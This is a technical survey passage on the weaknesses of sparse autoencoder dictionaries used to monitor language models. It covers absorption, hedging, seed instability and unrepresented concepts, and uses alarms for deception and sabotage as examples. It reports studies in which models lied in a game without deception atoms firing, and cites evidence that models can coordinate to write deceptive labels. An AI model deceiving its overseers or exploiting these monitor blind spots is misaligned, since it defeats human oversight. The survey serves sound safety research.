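Kim and colleagues point out that the process is circular because language models both write the labels and judge them. They also cite evidence that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels, which is a serious problem if the labels are meant to expose a misbehaving model. Their system compares the output of three description writers on three metrics and helps a person decide what went wrong. A better description can fix a label that overlooks a shared suffix or tone, but not an atom that is active on unrelated texts.

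Labels may also be accurate but too vague to identify an atom. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 hand-labelled atoms and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" alone described 101 atoms. On average, knowing an atom's label left about as much uncertainty as choosing among seven equally likely atoms. Some labels were repeated because the atoms came from several layers, so a monitor that reads one layer would have fewer duplicates.

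An even bigger problem for a monitor is that an atom can activate on texts about deception but not when the model itself deceives. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put models in a game where lying about their secret role helped them win. All 38 models lied at least once. In a public SAE for one of Google's Gemma models, the atoms labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one of the expected atoms, "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active.

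Turning deception-related atoms up and down in Llama 3.3 70B didn't stop the model from lying, although the same technique could stop it from mentioning bananas. The study is small and preliminary and gives no detection rates, so it shows that these labels can fail badly but not how often.

### One concept, several atoms

A wider dictionary often splits a concept that a narrower one represents with a single atom. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for atoms that detect a word's first letter in Gemma-2-2B. In one dictionary, they found one atom for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". To find such splits, they trained a classifier on one atom, then on two, and so on. If an extra atom raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of the concept. Splitting a concept does little harm if the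 operator knows about all its atoms.

Other splits make less sense. Kim and colleagues give the example of two atoms that respond to different mathematical terms for no apparent reason. Each atom looks fine by itself, so a test of individual labels can't detect the problem. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains that an SAE has a fixed number of atoms and no limit on how similar they can be. The way a concept splits may also change from one training run to the next.

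Concepts that matter for safety may be spread over many atoms. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) identified 112 deception-related atoms in a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input. The researchers told a model to keep a key secret, greatly strengthened or weakened one atom at a time, and recorded the atoms that changed whether the model revealed the key. This criterion is loose, because such large changes might alter the answer for reasons unrelated to deception.

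*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that information about whether a statement is correct is similarly spread across many atoms. In the small model GPT-2, 307 of 24,576 atoms correlated significantly with correctness, but each explained less than 6% of the variance, while linear probes explained at least 35%. But the SAE came from a middle layer and probes worked best near the end of the model, so part of the gap may be due to the choice of layer.

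Suppose five atoms each respond to a different fifth of a model's lies. An alarm on one of them catches 20% of the lies. An alarm that triggers when any of the five responds catches every lie, but it also triggers on all their false positives. If each atom has an independent false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate is 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%. With 112 atoms, it would be 68%.

### How an alarm on "deception" misses lies

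Absorption is harder to deal with than splitting. In absorption, a general atom stays inactive in some cases that its label covers. Let d be the direction for deception and t a perpendicular direction for concealing an insider trade. Concealing an insider trade is always deceptive, so t never appears without d. The table shows two dictionaries that both rebuild the activations perfectly.

| Text | Activation | Code with separate atoms | Code after absorption |
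|---|---|---|---|
| A lie in a game | d | deception 1 | deception 1 |
| A concealed insider trade | d + t | deception 1, insider trading 1 | insider trading 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the insider trading atom points along (d + t)/√2, so it includes the deception direction. This dictionary can represent the concealed trade with one active atom of weight 1.41, instead of two whose weights sum to 2. Both dictionaries have zero rebuilding error, so the sparsity penalty favours absorption. The encoder can produce this code by using the row d − t for deception, which scores 1 on an ordinary lie and 1 − 1 = 0 on a concealed trade.

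An alarm that requires a deception weight of at least 0.5 will therefore miss every concealed trade, even though the deception direction is fully present and a linear probe along d would read 1. If concealed trades make up 10% of the lies in a test set, recall is still 90%. If the operator uses the monitor on a trading agent, recall could fall close to zero.

The usual label test is unlikely to reveal the gap, because "deception" correctly describes every text on which the atom is active. If one text in 1,000 contains a concealed trade, a sample of 50 random texts has a 5% chance of including one.

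Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in real dictionaries. One atom in Gemma-2-2B detected words that start with "s", with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a narrower atom for that word was active instead. The narrower atom pointed only slightly in the "starts with s" direction, but it was about five times as active as the general atom usually was, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

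They then removed the narrow "short" atom from the activation and measured how this affected the model's ability to give the word's first letter. The effect was much larger than for any other atom, but it was no longer significant when they first deleted the "starts with s" component from the "short" atom. The model was therefore using first-letter information that the dictionary had moved into that atom.

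Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was worse in wider and sparser dictionaries. The evidence comes from spelling tasks in models with at most about two billion parameters, and nobody has measured how much absorption affects atoms for deception. Absorption could explain some of the inactive atoms in *The Secret Agenda*, but so could inaccurate labels, and DeLeeuw and colleagues didn't test for absorption.

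An operator can look for absorption by training a probe for deception and finding the texts that the probe detects but the atom misses. If another atom is active on those texts and points partly along the probe's direction, it has probably absorbed the concept, and the alarm should include it. But this requires labelled examples of deception, and an operator who has those could use the probe instead.

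### When a dictionary is too narrow

A narrower dictionary reduces absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few atoms mixes correlated concepts together.

Suppose a dictionary has only one atom and no constant terms. In its training data, 30% of activations contain only deception, 10% contain both deception and finance, and the rest contain neither. Each concept has weight 1 when present, and the directions for deception (d) and finance (f) are perpendicular. An atom along d never accounts for finance, so its average squared error is 0.1. An atom along 0.96d + 0.29f reduces the error to 0.07, the lowest a single atom can reach. The examples that activate this atom most strongly still all contain deception, so people would probably name it "deception".

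If this monitor is run on an honest bank report with a finance weight of 2, the atom's reading is 0.58, which causes a false alarm at a threshold of 0.5. Hedging can also cause misses. When two concepts occur together less often than chance predicts, the atom for one includes a negative amount of the other, so a deceptive text about finance would score too low.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 atoms to trained SAEs and continued training them. An old atom that had partly represented a concept should lose that component once the concept has its own atom. In one case, they added a single atom, which came to represent links to CSS files (web page style sheets). The old atom that changed most represented "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. Hedging was far worse in dictionaries with 4,096 or fewer atoms, but it still occurred at 65,536, the largest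 size tested.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training nested groups of atoms to each reconstruct the activation alone. The groups might be the first 128 atoms, the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary. A general atom in the first group can't leave a gap for a more specific atom in a later group to fill, because the first group must reconstruct the activation without that atom. However, the first group is itself a very small dictionary, so hedging occurs there.

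Absorption subtracts the narrow concept from the general atom's encoder row, while hedging adds it. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the smaller groups less influence on the loss, so that the two effects would partly cancel. Giving each group about 0.75 times the influence of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores over both standard and Matryoshka SAEs. This weighting didn't eliminate either fault, and a single setting can't always balance every pair of concepts.

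### From tokens to conversations

An SAE with 128 active atoms per token produces about 64,000 weights for a 500-token reply. A monitor has to combine, or pool, these into something smaller. It can take each atom's maximum over the tokens, which preserves brief signals, or its sum, which favours concepts that persist.

Pooling can't add concepts that the dictionary failed to learn, and the ordinary loss does little to make an SAE learn concepts that extend over many tokens. The loss treats each activation separately, so shuffling the tokens' activations wouldn't change it. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, prove this for image patches, where an atom for an object can be inactive on patches in the middle of the object. When they changed the loss to take neighbouring patches into account, SAEs recovered known concepts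 better in 288 of 300 tests on artificial data.

For conversations, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, propose a simpler change. They average the activations over all T tokens in one turn by the user or the assistant,

x̄ = (x₁ + … + x_T) / T

and train an SAE to rebuild x̄. Details that vary from token to token mostly cancel out, while the topic, tone and purpose of the turn remain. The whole turn then has about 128 active atoms, however long it is. Feeding averages to an ordinary SAE doesn't work nearly as well. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, it left 35.5% of the squared length unexplained, compared with 9.7% for an SAE trained on averages.

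In one example, the model claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the correct answer is 88. The ordinary SAE's strongest atoms were about digits and numerical reasoning. The turn-averaged SAE had an atom described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". Der and colleagues chose this example because the contrast was clear, but they also compared the methods on 2,000 turns, with a Claude model as the judge.

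| Atoms listed for the judge | Judge picked the right turn out of ten |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, maximum over tokens | 95.0% |
| Ordinary SAE, sum over tokens | 87.0% |
| Turn-averaged SAE | 73.9% |

The ordinary atoms often referred to particular words, which made a turn easy to recognise. But when asked which list described a turn more completely, the judge preferred the turn-averaged atoms to the ordinary SAE's maximum in 79.7% of comparisons. These tests measure how well descriptions match a text. Nobody has yet shown that turn-averaged atoms catch more harmful conversations.

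Turn averages are likely to miss short signals, just as averaging a probe's scores can hide a few high ones. A monitor for a single malicious instruction in a long document should therefore keep the maximum over tokens. Turn averages suit traits that run through a whole reply, such as a persona or a consistently manipulative tone.

Der and colleagues also trained a nested SAE to do both. Half of its atoms must reconstruct the turn's average, and all of them together the individual token activations. It left 11.6% of the averages and 16.7% of the token activations unexplained, only slightly more than the 9.7% and 16.2% left by two specialised SAEs. But the judge rated its descriptions less complete than those of either specialised SAE, so good reconstruction again didn't guarantee useful names.

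## When training recovers the directions the model uses

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and have atoms with convincing names, even if those atoms aren't the directions the model uses. Absorption and hedging both cause this. Dictionary learning theory covers a simpler case, in which every activation is a sparse combination of atoms from an unknown true dictionary. The question is when a dictionary fitted to the activations must match the true one.

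A learned dictionary can match the model's own only up to the order and sign of its atoms. The atom for deception may be number 7 in one dictionary and number 3,012 in the other, and flipping the signs of both an atom and its weight leaves Dz unchanged.

### How sparsity identifies atoms

If only one atom is active at a time, every activation lies on a line through the origin in the direction of that atom, so the lines give the atoms' directions. If there are three atoms in three dimensions, for deception, finance and medicine, and two are active at a time, the activations lie on three planes. The deception–finance plane and the deception–medicine plane cross in a single line, which gives the direction of the deception atom.

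But if deception occurs only with finance, only one plane in the data contains the deception direction. The finance direction is still identifiable because finance also occurs with medicine, but any other direction in the deception–finance plane could take the place of the deception direction.

In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove a general version of this argument. They assume that two different codes with k active atoms never produce the same activation, and that the data include at least k + 1 randomly weighted activations for every possible set of k atoms. Any dictionary of the same size that exactly reconstructs each activation with k active atoms is then the true one, whatever algorithm found it. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) extend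 the result to noisy data, where the learned dictionary is close to the true one instead of identical.

No real dataset could include every combination of atoms. With 16,384 atoms and five active at a time, the theorem requires about 6 × 10¹⁹ activations, while a typical training set has hundreds of millions.

### Theorems that need less data

Stronger assumptions about the codes greatly reduce this number. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) assume that there are as many atoms as dimensions, there is no noise, and each atom is active randomly and independently of the others. In n dimensions, about n log n activations then determine the dictionary. For 4,096 dimensions, that is about 34,000 multiplied by an unknown constant. If only about one atom is active at a time, much less data would not be enough, because every atom has to appear at least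 once.

The algorithm looks for directions whose dot product with the activations is zero as often as possible. If each atom is active 5% of the time, a direction that isolates one atom gives a nonzero dot product on 5% of activations, while a direction that mixes two gives one on almost 10%. The algorithm provably works with up to about √n active atoms, or 64 in this case, but the proof requires more data, about a billion activations if the unknown constant is one.

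Superposition needs more atoms than dimensions. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) gives an algorithm that allows this by comparing activations in pairs. When atoms are nearly perpendicular, two activations with no atom in common have a dot product close to zero, so a larger dot product means they share an atom. The algorithm groups the activations that share an atom, and the direction in which the group varies most is that atom. For 16,384 atoms with five active, this takes roughly 100 million activations, again ignoring constants. The main theorem assumes that all atoms are active about equally often, that small groups of them don't occur together much more often than they would by chance, and that each atom's weights are similar in size and average zero.

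People don't train sparse autoencoders with either algorithm. In *Sparse and spurious*, Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014) come closer to practice by studying a loss much like a ReLU autoencoder's, with a squared error and a penalty on absolute weights. They prove that this loss has a local minimum near the true dictionary, even with some noise and some activations unrelated to the dictionary. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training from a random start will reach this minimum. It also assumes that each activation gets its best weights, which an autoencoder's encoder only approximates.

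### Where language models strain the assumptions

The theorem of Gribonval and colleagues requires that no atom has a total overlap of more than 1/4 with any k others. A single pair of near-synonyms with a cosine of 0.8 violates this. The theorem also requires every set of k atoms to be equally likely, but concepts in text occur in related groups. A text about jazz is always about music, and a text about insider trading is nearly always about finance.

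Dangerous concepts may also appear in too few different contexts. If nearly all the training texts about nerve agents are news reports, the data contain few of the combinations needed to separate the two concepts. Concept frequencies differ by orders of magnitude, and the weights in a standard autoencoder can't average zero because none of them is negative. Real activations also leave a large remainder that may not behave like noise.

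Recovery can still succeed when the theorems' assumptions don't hold, because those assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. Pursuit algorithms with a known dictionary also work far outside the conditions their guarantees cover. But the theorems don't guarantee that a dictionary learned from a language model recovers the directions the model uses.

### The most common concepts come first

Nobody knows how many concepts a model represents, and a learned dictionary probably has room for only some of them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask what such an undersized dictionary learns if the model's representations are exact sparse combinations of a larger set of true atoms. Their "recovery principle" is that a dictionary with m atoms recovers every true atom whose frequency p satisfies

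p ≥ C · T(m)

Here T(m) is the combined frequency of all the true atoms except the m most common, and C is an unknown constant. The dictionary must use the right number of active atoms and rebuild the activations nearly as well as any dictionary of its size could. For any two true atoms, each must sometimes occur without the other.

The principle therefore covers a rare concept only if everything the dictionary leaves out is, in total, even rarer. Suppose an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common atom is a hundredth as frequent as the first. With C = 1, the guarantee then covers about √m of the m atoms in a dictionary, or 362 of 131,072. In the researchers' simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share than the bound guarantees.

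Hierarchies need a separate theorem, because a narrow concept such as jazz never occurs without the broader one. Peng and colleagues prove it for families of one parent and two children. A family needs three atoms, so a dictionary of size m has room for m/3 families, and it recovers those whose frequency is high enough compared with that of all the remaining ones. For these families, the theorem guarantees atoms that are active on the right texts, but not atoms that point in the right directions. If a child c is active only when its parent p is, then for any λ ≥ 0

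z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − λa_p)

The two sides describe the same activation with different child directions. Both parent atoms are active on the same texts, but the parent on the right has a higher weight whenever the child is active, which could affect an alarm that uses a threshold on that weight.

The theory also predicts that absorption goes away once a dictionary is large enough. A small dictionary has one atom for the whole family. A medium one has an atom for each combination of parent and child, so the general atom disappears or misses some cases. In a large one, the general atom returns. Peng and colleagues found this pattern for the letter "a" in autoencoders trained on a Gemini embedding model, which turns each text into a single vector. The table shows how often the best atom for "a" was active on inputs with four different beginnings.

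| Atoms in dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active atoms as the largest one. Limiting active atoms too strictly may therefore cause more absorption than making the dictionary too small. This is hard to reconcile with the finding in *A is for Absorption* that larger dictionaries have more absorption.

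Two broader tests also came out as predicted. In dictionaries with 4,096 atoms, about 70% of the atoms had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each of five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their atoms. The median for principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, was 1%. These tests compare learned dictionaries with one another, so they can't directly show that the shared atoms are directions the model uses. Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested the theory on residual streams, which a safety monitor would usually read.

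### Why training can skip a rare danger

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a way of allocating a limited number of atoms to concepts. The average loss is a sum of each concept's frequency times the loss when it occurs. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the value of a new atom is therefore its frequency times the squared error it removes. Suppose there is room for one more atom, and these are the candidates:

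| New atom | Frequency | Squared error removed when active | Saving per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare dangerous concept | 1 token in 10 million | 100 | 0.00001 |
| Finer split of a common concept | 1 token in 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The split lowers the total training loss ten times as much as learning the dangerous concept would, so training produces the split, even though the dangerous concept makes 10,000 times as much difference when it occurs. In a training set of 500 million tokens, the dangerous concept would appear only about 50 times. A developer could reverse this outcome by making texts with the dangerous concept more than ten times as common in the training data, but only for a danger they already know about.

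Some common concepts may be usefully split almost endlessly. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points around a circle, a simple model of a concept that varies continuously, and the loss kept falling as dozens of atoms covered ever smaller arcs. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra atoms soon stopped helping. They then simulated a dictionary of 100 million atoms in which the most common concept could keep absorbing atoms, as the circle did, and the dictionary represented only 3 million concepts. They don't know whether this happens in real models.

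*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that training favours common concepts. It tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, with frequencies ranging from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

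Rarity wasn't the only obstacle, though. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three still recovered almost none. The test is also hard because about 20 concepts are active at once in only 100 dimensions. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so these percentages may not apply to them.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Nobody has a list of the true directions in a real language model, so researchers run a weaker test. They train an autoencoder twice, changing only the random seed that sets its starting weights, and check whether they get the same result. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the atoms of two such autoencoders, each with 32,768 atoms, trained on the small model Pythia-160M. They counted an atom as shared if its encoder row and its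 direction both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. Only 42% of the atoms were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 atoms per autoencoder, 30% were shared.

The share of unmatched atoms fell slowly as runs were added. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in one dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these atoms were rarely active, but some had clear meanings. One detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine with its partner in the second run was only 0.10. Whether a monitor has an atom for a particular danger may therefore depend partly on the seed.

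In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 to find out which atoms recur across training runs. On average, an atom had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but most atoms had matches in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable atoms were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and removing them barely affected the reconstruction. They were also often trivial, and automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable atoms.

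The individual unstable atoms differed between runs, but the subspace they spanned was much the same. This resembles the deception–finance plane, where the data determine the plane but not the directions within it. Some of the disagreement between seeds therefore comes from using different axes for the same content.

### Making runs agree

One remedy is to keep only the atoms that recur across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the most reproducible ones to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, the new autoencoder explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. This selection could weaken a safety monitor, because rare atoms tend to be unstable, so an atom for a rare danger could be among the first discarded.

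Other remedies change how the autoencoder computes its codes. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that even a perfectly stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. For some dictionaries, two encoders can rebuild the data equally well but activate different atoms, so a monitor's alarms could change even if its dictionary doesn't.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that two runs must nearly agree on both atoms and codes if their reconstruction errors are small and the atoms active in any two activations are, taken together, close to perpendicular. The second condition is the restricted isometry property applied only to combinations that actually occur, so it is practical to measure. The theorem also requires the weights and combinations of atoms to vary, with no two atoms always active together.

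They then made three changes to a TopK autoencoder, one after another. The table shows the overlap between the active atoms of two runs, meaning the number active in both divided by the number active in at least one.

| Autoencoder | Overlap, artificial data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Squared error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11% | 40% | 0.166 |
| Negative weights allowed | 49% | 63% | 0.177 |
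| Penalty on similar active atoms added | 49% | 53% | 0.179 |
| Five-step encoder added | 99.7% | 38% | 0.148 |

Each code has 40 active atoms, so an overlap of 40% means that two runs share about 23 of them. The complete method was almost perfectly stable on artificial data but slightly less stable than plain TopK on Pythia, where it also had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training has trouble finding the best solution.

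Another possible danger is that a more powerful encoder compensates for a bad dictionary. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that matching-pursuit autoencoders did this by using the interference between overlapping concepts to reduce their error without learning the true directions.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) had more success on real activations by removing the encoder. Their method, ConSDL, uses FISTA to search for a new code for every activation during training. It then refits the weights to undo the shrinkage caused by the sparsity penalty, and it penalises active atoms that are too similar. The refit matters a great deal. On Pythia-160M, sparse coding alone left 9,767 of 12,288 atoms permanently inactive, while the complete method left none.

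On artificial data, ConSDL recovered almost the entire dictionary in all 16 settings. Standard autoencoders did much worse when there were many atoms or very uneven frequencies. Across four small language and vision models, matched ConSDL atoms from different runs had an average cosine of 0.84. This was only 1.9% better than the strongest existing method, although agreement of weights was 13.3% better. The atoms were more stable but not clearly better detectors. On 113 classification tasks with Pythia, the best single atom had an average AUROC of 0.73, the same as BatchTopK. ConSDL also takes more computation, and Choi and colleagues haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters.

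### Agreement without recovery

If two training runs produce different dictionaries, at most one can be correct, so a method that reliably recovers the correct dictionary must produce the same one every time. But a method can also produce the same incorrect dictionary every time. Principal component analysis, for example, normally finds the same directions whenever it runs on the same data, whether or not the model uses them.

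Runs with different seeds use the same data and loss, so they can produce the same errors. In the earlier example of hedging, every successful run would learn the same wrong direction, a mixture of deception and finance.

Choi and colleagues found that agreement between runs correlated strongly with recovery in their artificial data, at 0.90 for atoms and 0.99 for weights. But the concepts in those data occurred independently, which removes the main cause of hedging. The correlation could be much weaker for text, and the researchers caution that agreement doesn't establish recovery.

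Agreement between dictionaries trained on different data is stronger evidence, because two collections of text are less likely to have the same accidental correlations. Good scores on the usual benchmarks add little to this evidence. Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of autoencoders at random values, or kept them close to their random starting points. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

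Comparing runs also can't reveal a concept that all of them have missed. If a danger is too rare to get an atom with one seed, it is probably too rare to get one with the others, so the dictionaries can agree perfectly even when they all lack it.

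## What happens to content that no dictionary entry covers

Suppose a model has a direction for sabotage and the monitor's dictionary has no atom for it. When the model plans sabotage, the activation x still contains that direction, so the decomposition x = Dz + r has to account for it. The direction can stay in the remainder r, where a monitor that reads only the code z misses it. It can also go to a similar atom and appear under the wrong name, or spread over several atoms, none of which means sabotage. These outcomes often occur together.

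### Where a missing concept goes

Suppose a dictionary has two atoms, software (1, 0, 0) and humour (0, 1, 0), and the direction for sabotage is (0.6, 0, 0.8). If the activation equals this direction, the best code gives software a weight of 0.6 and humour a weight of 0. The remainder, (0, 0, 0.8), holds 64% of the activation's squared length. Someone who reads only the code would conclude that the text mentions software.

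Now add an atom for pranks, (0, 0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with humour. The three atoms can rebuild sabotage exactly:

0.6·(1, 0, 0) − 0.6·(0, 1, 0) + 1·(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

The code now represents sabotage as a software prank with the humour taken out. The remainder is zero even though the dictionary has no entry for sabotage, so a small remainder doesn't prove that a dictionary covers what is in the activation.

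SAEs usually allow only non-negative weights, which rules out this solution.

| Dictionary | Software | Humour | Pranks | Length of remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two atoms | 0.6 | 0 | none | 0.8 |
| Three atoms, any weights | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Three atoms, non-negative weights | 0.6 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes this restriction geometrically. The vectors a dictionary can produce with non-negative weights form a cone, and the dictionary can rebuild a concept's direction exactly only if the direction lies inside that cone. The direction for sabotage lies outside the cone of these three atoms.

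In a large dictionary, banning negative weights does little to keep missing concepts in the remainder. If the atoms are random and number well over twice the dimensions, non-negative combinations of them can almost certainly produce any vector in the space. An SAE with 16,384 atoms for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B has about seven times as many atoms as dimensions. Its atoms aren't random, but the limit on how many can be active probably does more than the ban to keep missing concepts in the remainder.

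Scattering can happen even when a dictionary has plenty of room for the concept. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves that infinitely many TopK autoencoders can rebuild a single direction v with no error. The proof uses pairs of atoms tilted away from v by the same angle on opposite sides, so their sideways parts cancel. If the angle is 80°, each atom has a cosine of only 0.17 with v, and rebuilding v requires a weight of 2.88 on each. Deleting both atoms leaves a squared error of 1, but deleting only one leaves 8.3, because nothing cancels the remaining atom's sideways part.

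The proof doesn't show that training finds such pairs. A ReLU autoencoder's penalty would discourage this one, since the pair's weights add up to 5.76 instead of 1, but a TopK autoencoder has no such penalty.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) gives evidence that training can scatter concepts across many atoms. In 200 training runs on data with 256 known concepts, reconstruction error was close to the lowest possible, but only 215 of the 51,200 possible matches between a concept and an atom occurred. The learned codes had about ten times as many active atoms as the true codes. Such results depend heavily on the set-up. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, for example, TopK recovered 99.9% of equally common directions.

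### Atoms that are slightly wrong

A dictionary's atom for a concept can also point in a slightly wrong direction. Signal processing researchers call this basis mismatch. For example, a radar system might describe a signal as a few frequencies from a fixed grid. If a pure tone falls halfway between two grid frequencies, the nearest two get a weight of about 0.64 each, the next two 0.21, the next two 0.13, and so on. The nearest two account for only 81% of the tone's energy, and it takes about 40 frequencies to reach 99%.

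Chi, Scharf and colleagues (2011), in *Sensitivity to Basis Mismatch in Compressed Sensing*, worked out how much damage such errors can do. A simplified version of their argument assumes a dictionary of n perpendicular atoms, each an approximation of one true atom. Let β be the largest weight that any true atom has on a wrong atom in the dictionary. If k concepts are active, each wrong atom gets at most β times the sum of their absolute weights, so

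total absolute weight on wrong atoms ≤ (n − k) · β · ‖z‖₁

where z is the true code. Chi and colleagues prove that the error of the best k-atom code can grow in this way, in proportion to both the dictionary's size and the mismatch. They derive similar bounds for basis pursuit.

The consequences for a monitor are milder than this suggests. Suppose a single concept is active in a 4,096-dimensional space, its direction has a cosine of 0.9 with its atom, and the rest is spread evenly over the other 4,095 atoms. The wrong atoms get a total weight of 27.9, but each gets only 0.0068. A sparse code would give the right atom 0.9 and leave 19% of the squared length in the remainder, so an alarm for that concept would still work. The danger arises when a concept is faint, or when the errors from many active concepts happen to add up on one atom.

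These bounds show that the recovery guarantees for pursuit algorithms are fragile, because the guarantees assume exact atoms. Human-chosen directions are estimates from perhaps a few hundred texts, so they are unlikely to be exact. The bounds don't apply directly to a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions, or to a concept that has no approximate atom.

Adding more atoms has its own drawback. Teke, Gurbuz and Arikan (2013), in *Perturbed Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, point out that a finer grid makes neighbouring atoms more similar, which raises coherence and weakens the guarantees in a different way. A safety team that added "tampering" and "vandalism" in the hope of catching sabotage would have the same problem.

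Another approach is to correct the atoms. *Reducing Basis Mismatch in Harmonic Signal Recovery via Alternating Convex Search* (Nichols, Oh and Willett, 2014) describes a method that alternates between computing a sparse code and re-estimating the atoms from the data. This suits radar, where a corrected atom still represents a frequency. But if a monitor's "deception" atom is changed to fit the activations better, it may no longer represent deception.

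### When an unlisted concept distorts the listed ones

A human-chosen list can have perfect atoms and still lack something the monitor needs. Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure of this for image classifiers in 2020, called completeness. It compares how well concept scores alone support a decision with how well the full activations do:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy from activations − accuracy of guessing)

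If the concepts give 85% accuracy, the activations 95% and guessing 50%, completeness is (85 − 50)/(95 − 50), or 78%. The measure applies to one task at a time, so a list of concepts that is complete for phishing may be useless for sabotage. Concept leakage can inflate the score.

In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study a case in which the missing concept also disturbs the relationship between listed ones. Their example is someone who describes every place on Earth by its distance from each pole. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. They measure these distances along a sphere that shrinks with depth, so descending brings a traveller closer to both poles. The relationship between the two distances makes sense only once depth is on the list.

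A monitor's dictionary could have entries for "friendly" and "threatening" but none for coercion. Polite blackmail would score high on both, which would look contradictory because the two usually don't occur together.

The formal test uses two listed concepts and one atom from an SAE. If the listed concepts have similarity Z with each other and similarities S₁ and S₂ with the atom, the three are "frustrated" when

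sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ · S₂)

Z is negative for the distances to the two poles. Both distances fall with depth, so S₁ and S₂ are negative and their product is positive. The method gives more weight to directions that affect a classifier's answer near its decision boundary, so the similarities aren't ordinary cosines.

Parisini and colleagues also derive the best accuracy that listed concepts can achieve, assuming normally distributed concepts and a yes-or-no label that depends on a weighted sum of them:

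accuracy = ½ + (1/π) · arctan √[(T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / (T₄ + σ²)]

T₁ is the influence of the listed concepts, and T₂ measures whether the unlisted ones reinforce or oppose it. T₃ is the part of the unlisted influence that the listed concepts can predict, T₄ is the part they can't, and σ² is noise in the labels. For one listed and one unlisted concept with equal influence, T₁ = T₄ = 1, no noise, and a covariance of c between them, T₂ = c and T₃ = c²:

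| Covariance of listed and unlisted concept | Best accuracy from the listed concept |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (reinforcing) | 81% |
| 0 (unrelated) | 75% |
| −0.5 (opposing) | 65% |

An unlisted concept reduces a classifier's performance most when it tends to push the decision in the opposite direction from the listed concepts. In 600 simulated datasets, classifiers limited to the listed concepts did significantly worse in this case than in the other two. Classifiers that used the full activations did about equally well whether the unlisted concept opposed or reinforced the listed ones, so the activations still contained the missing information.

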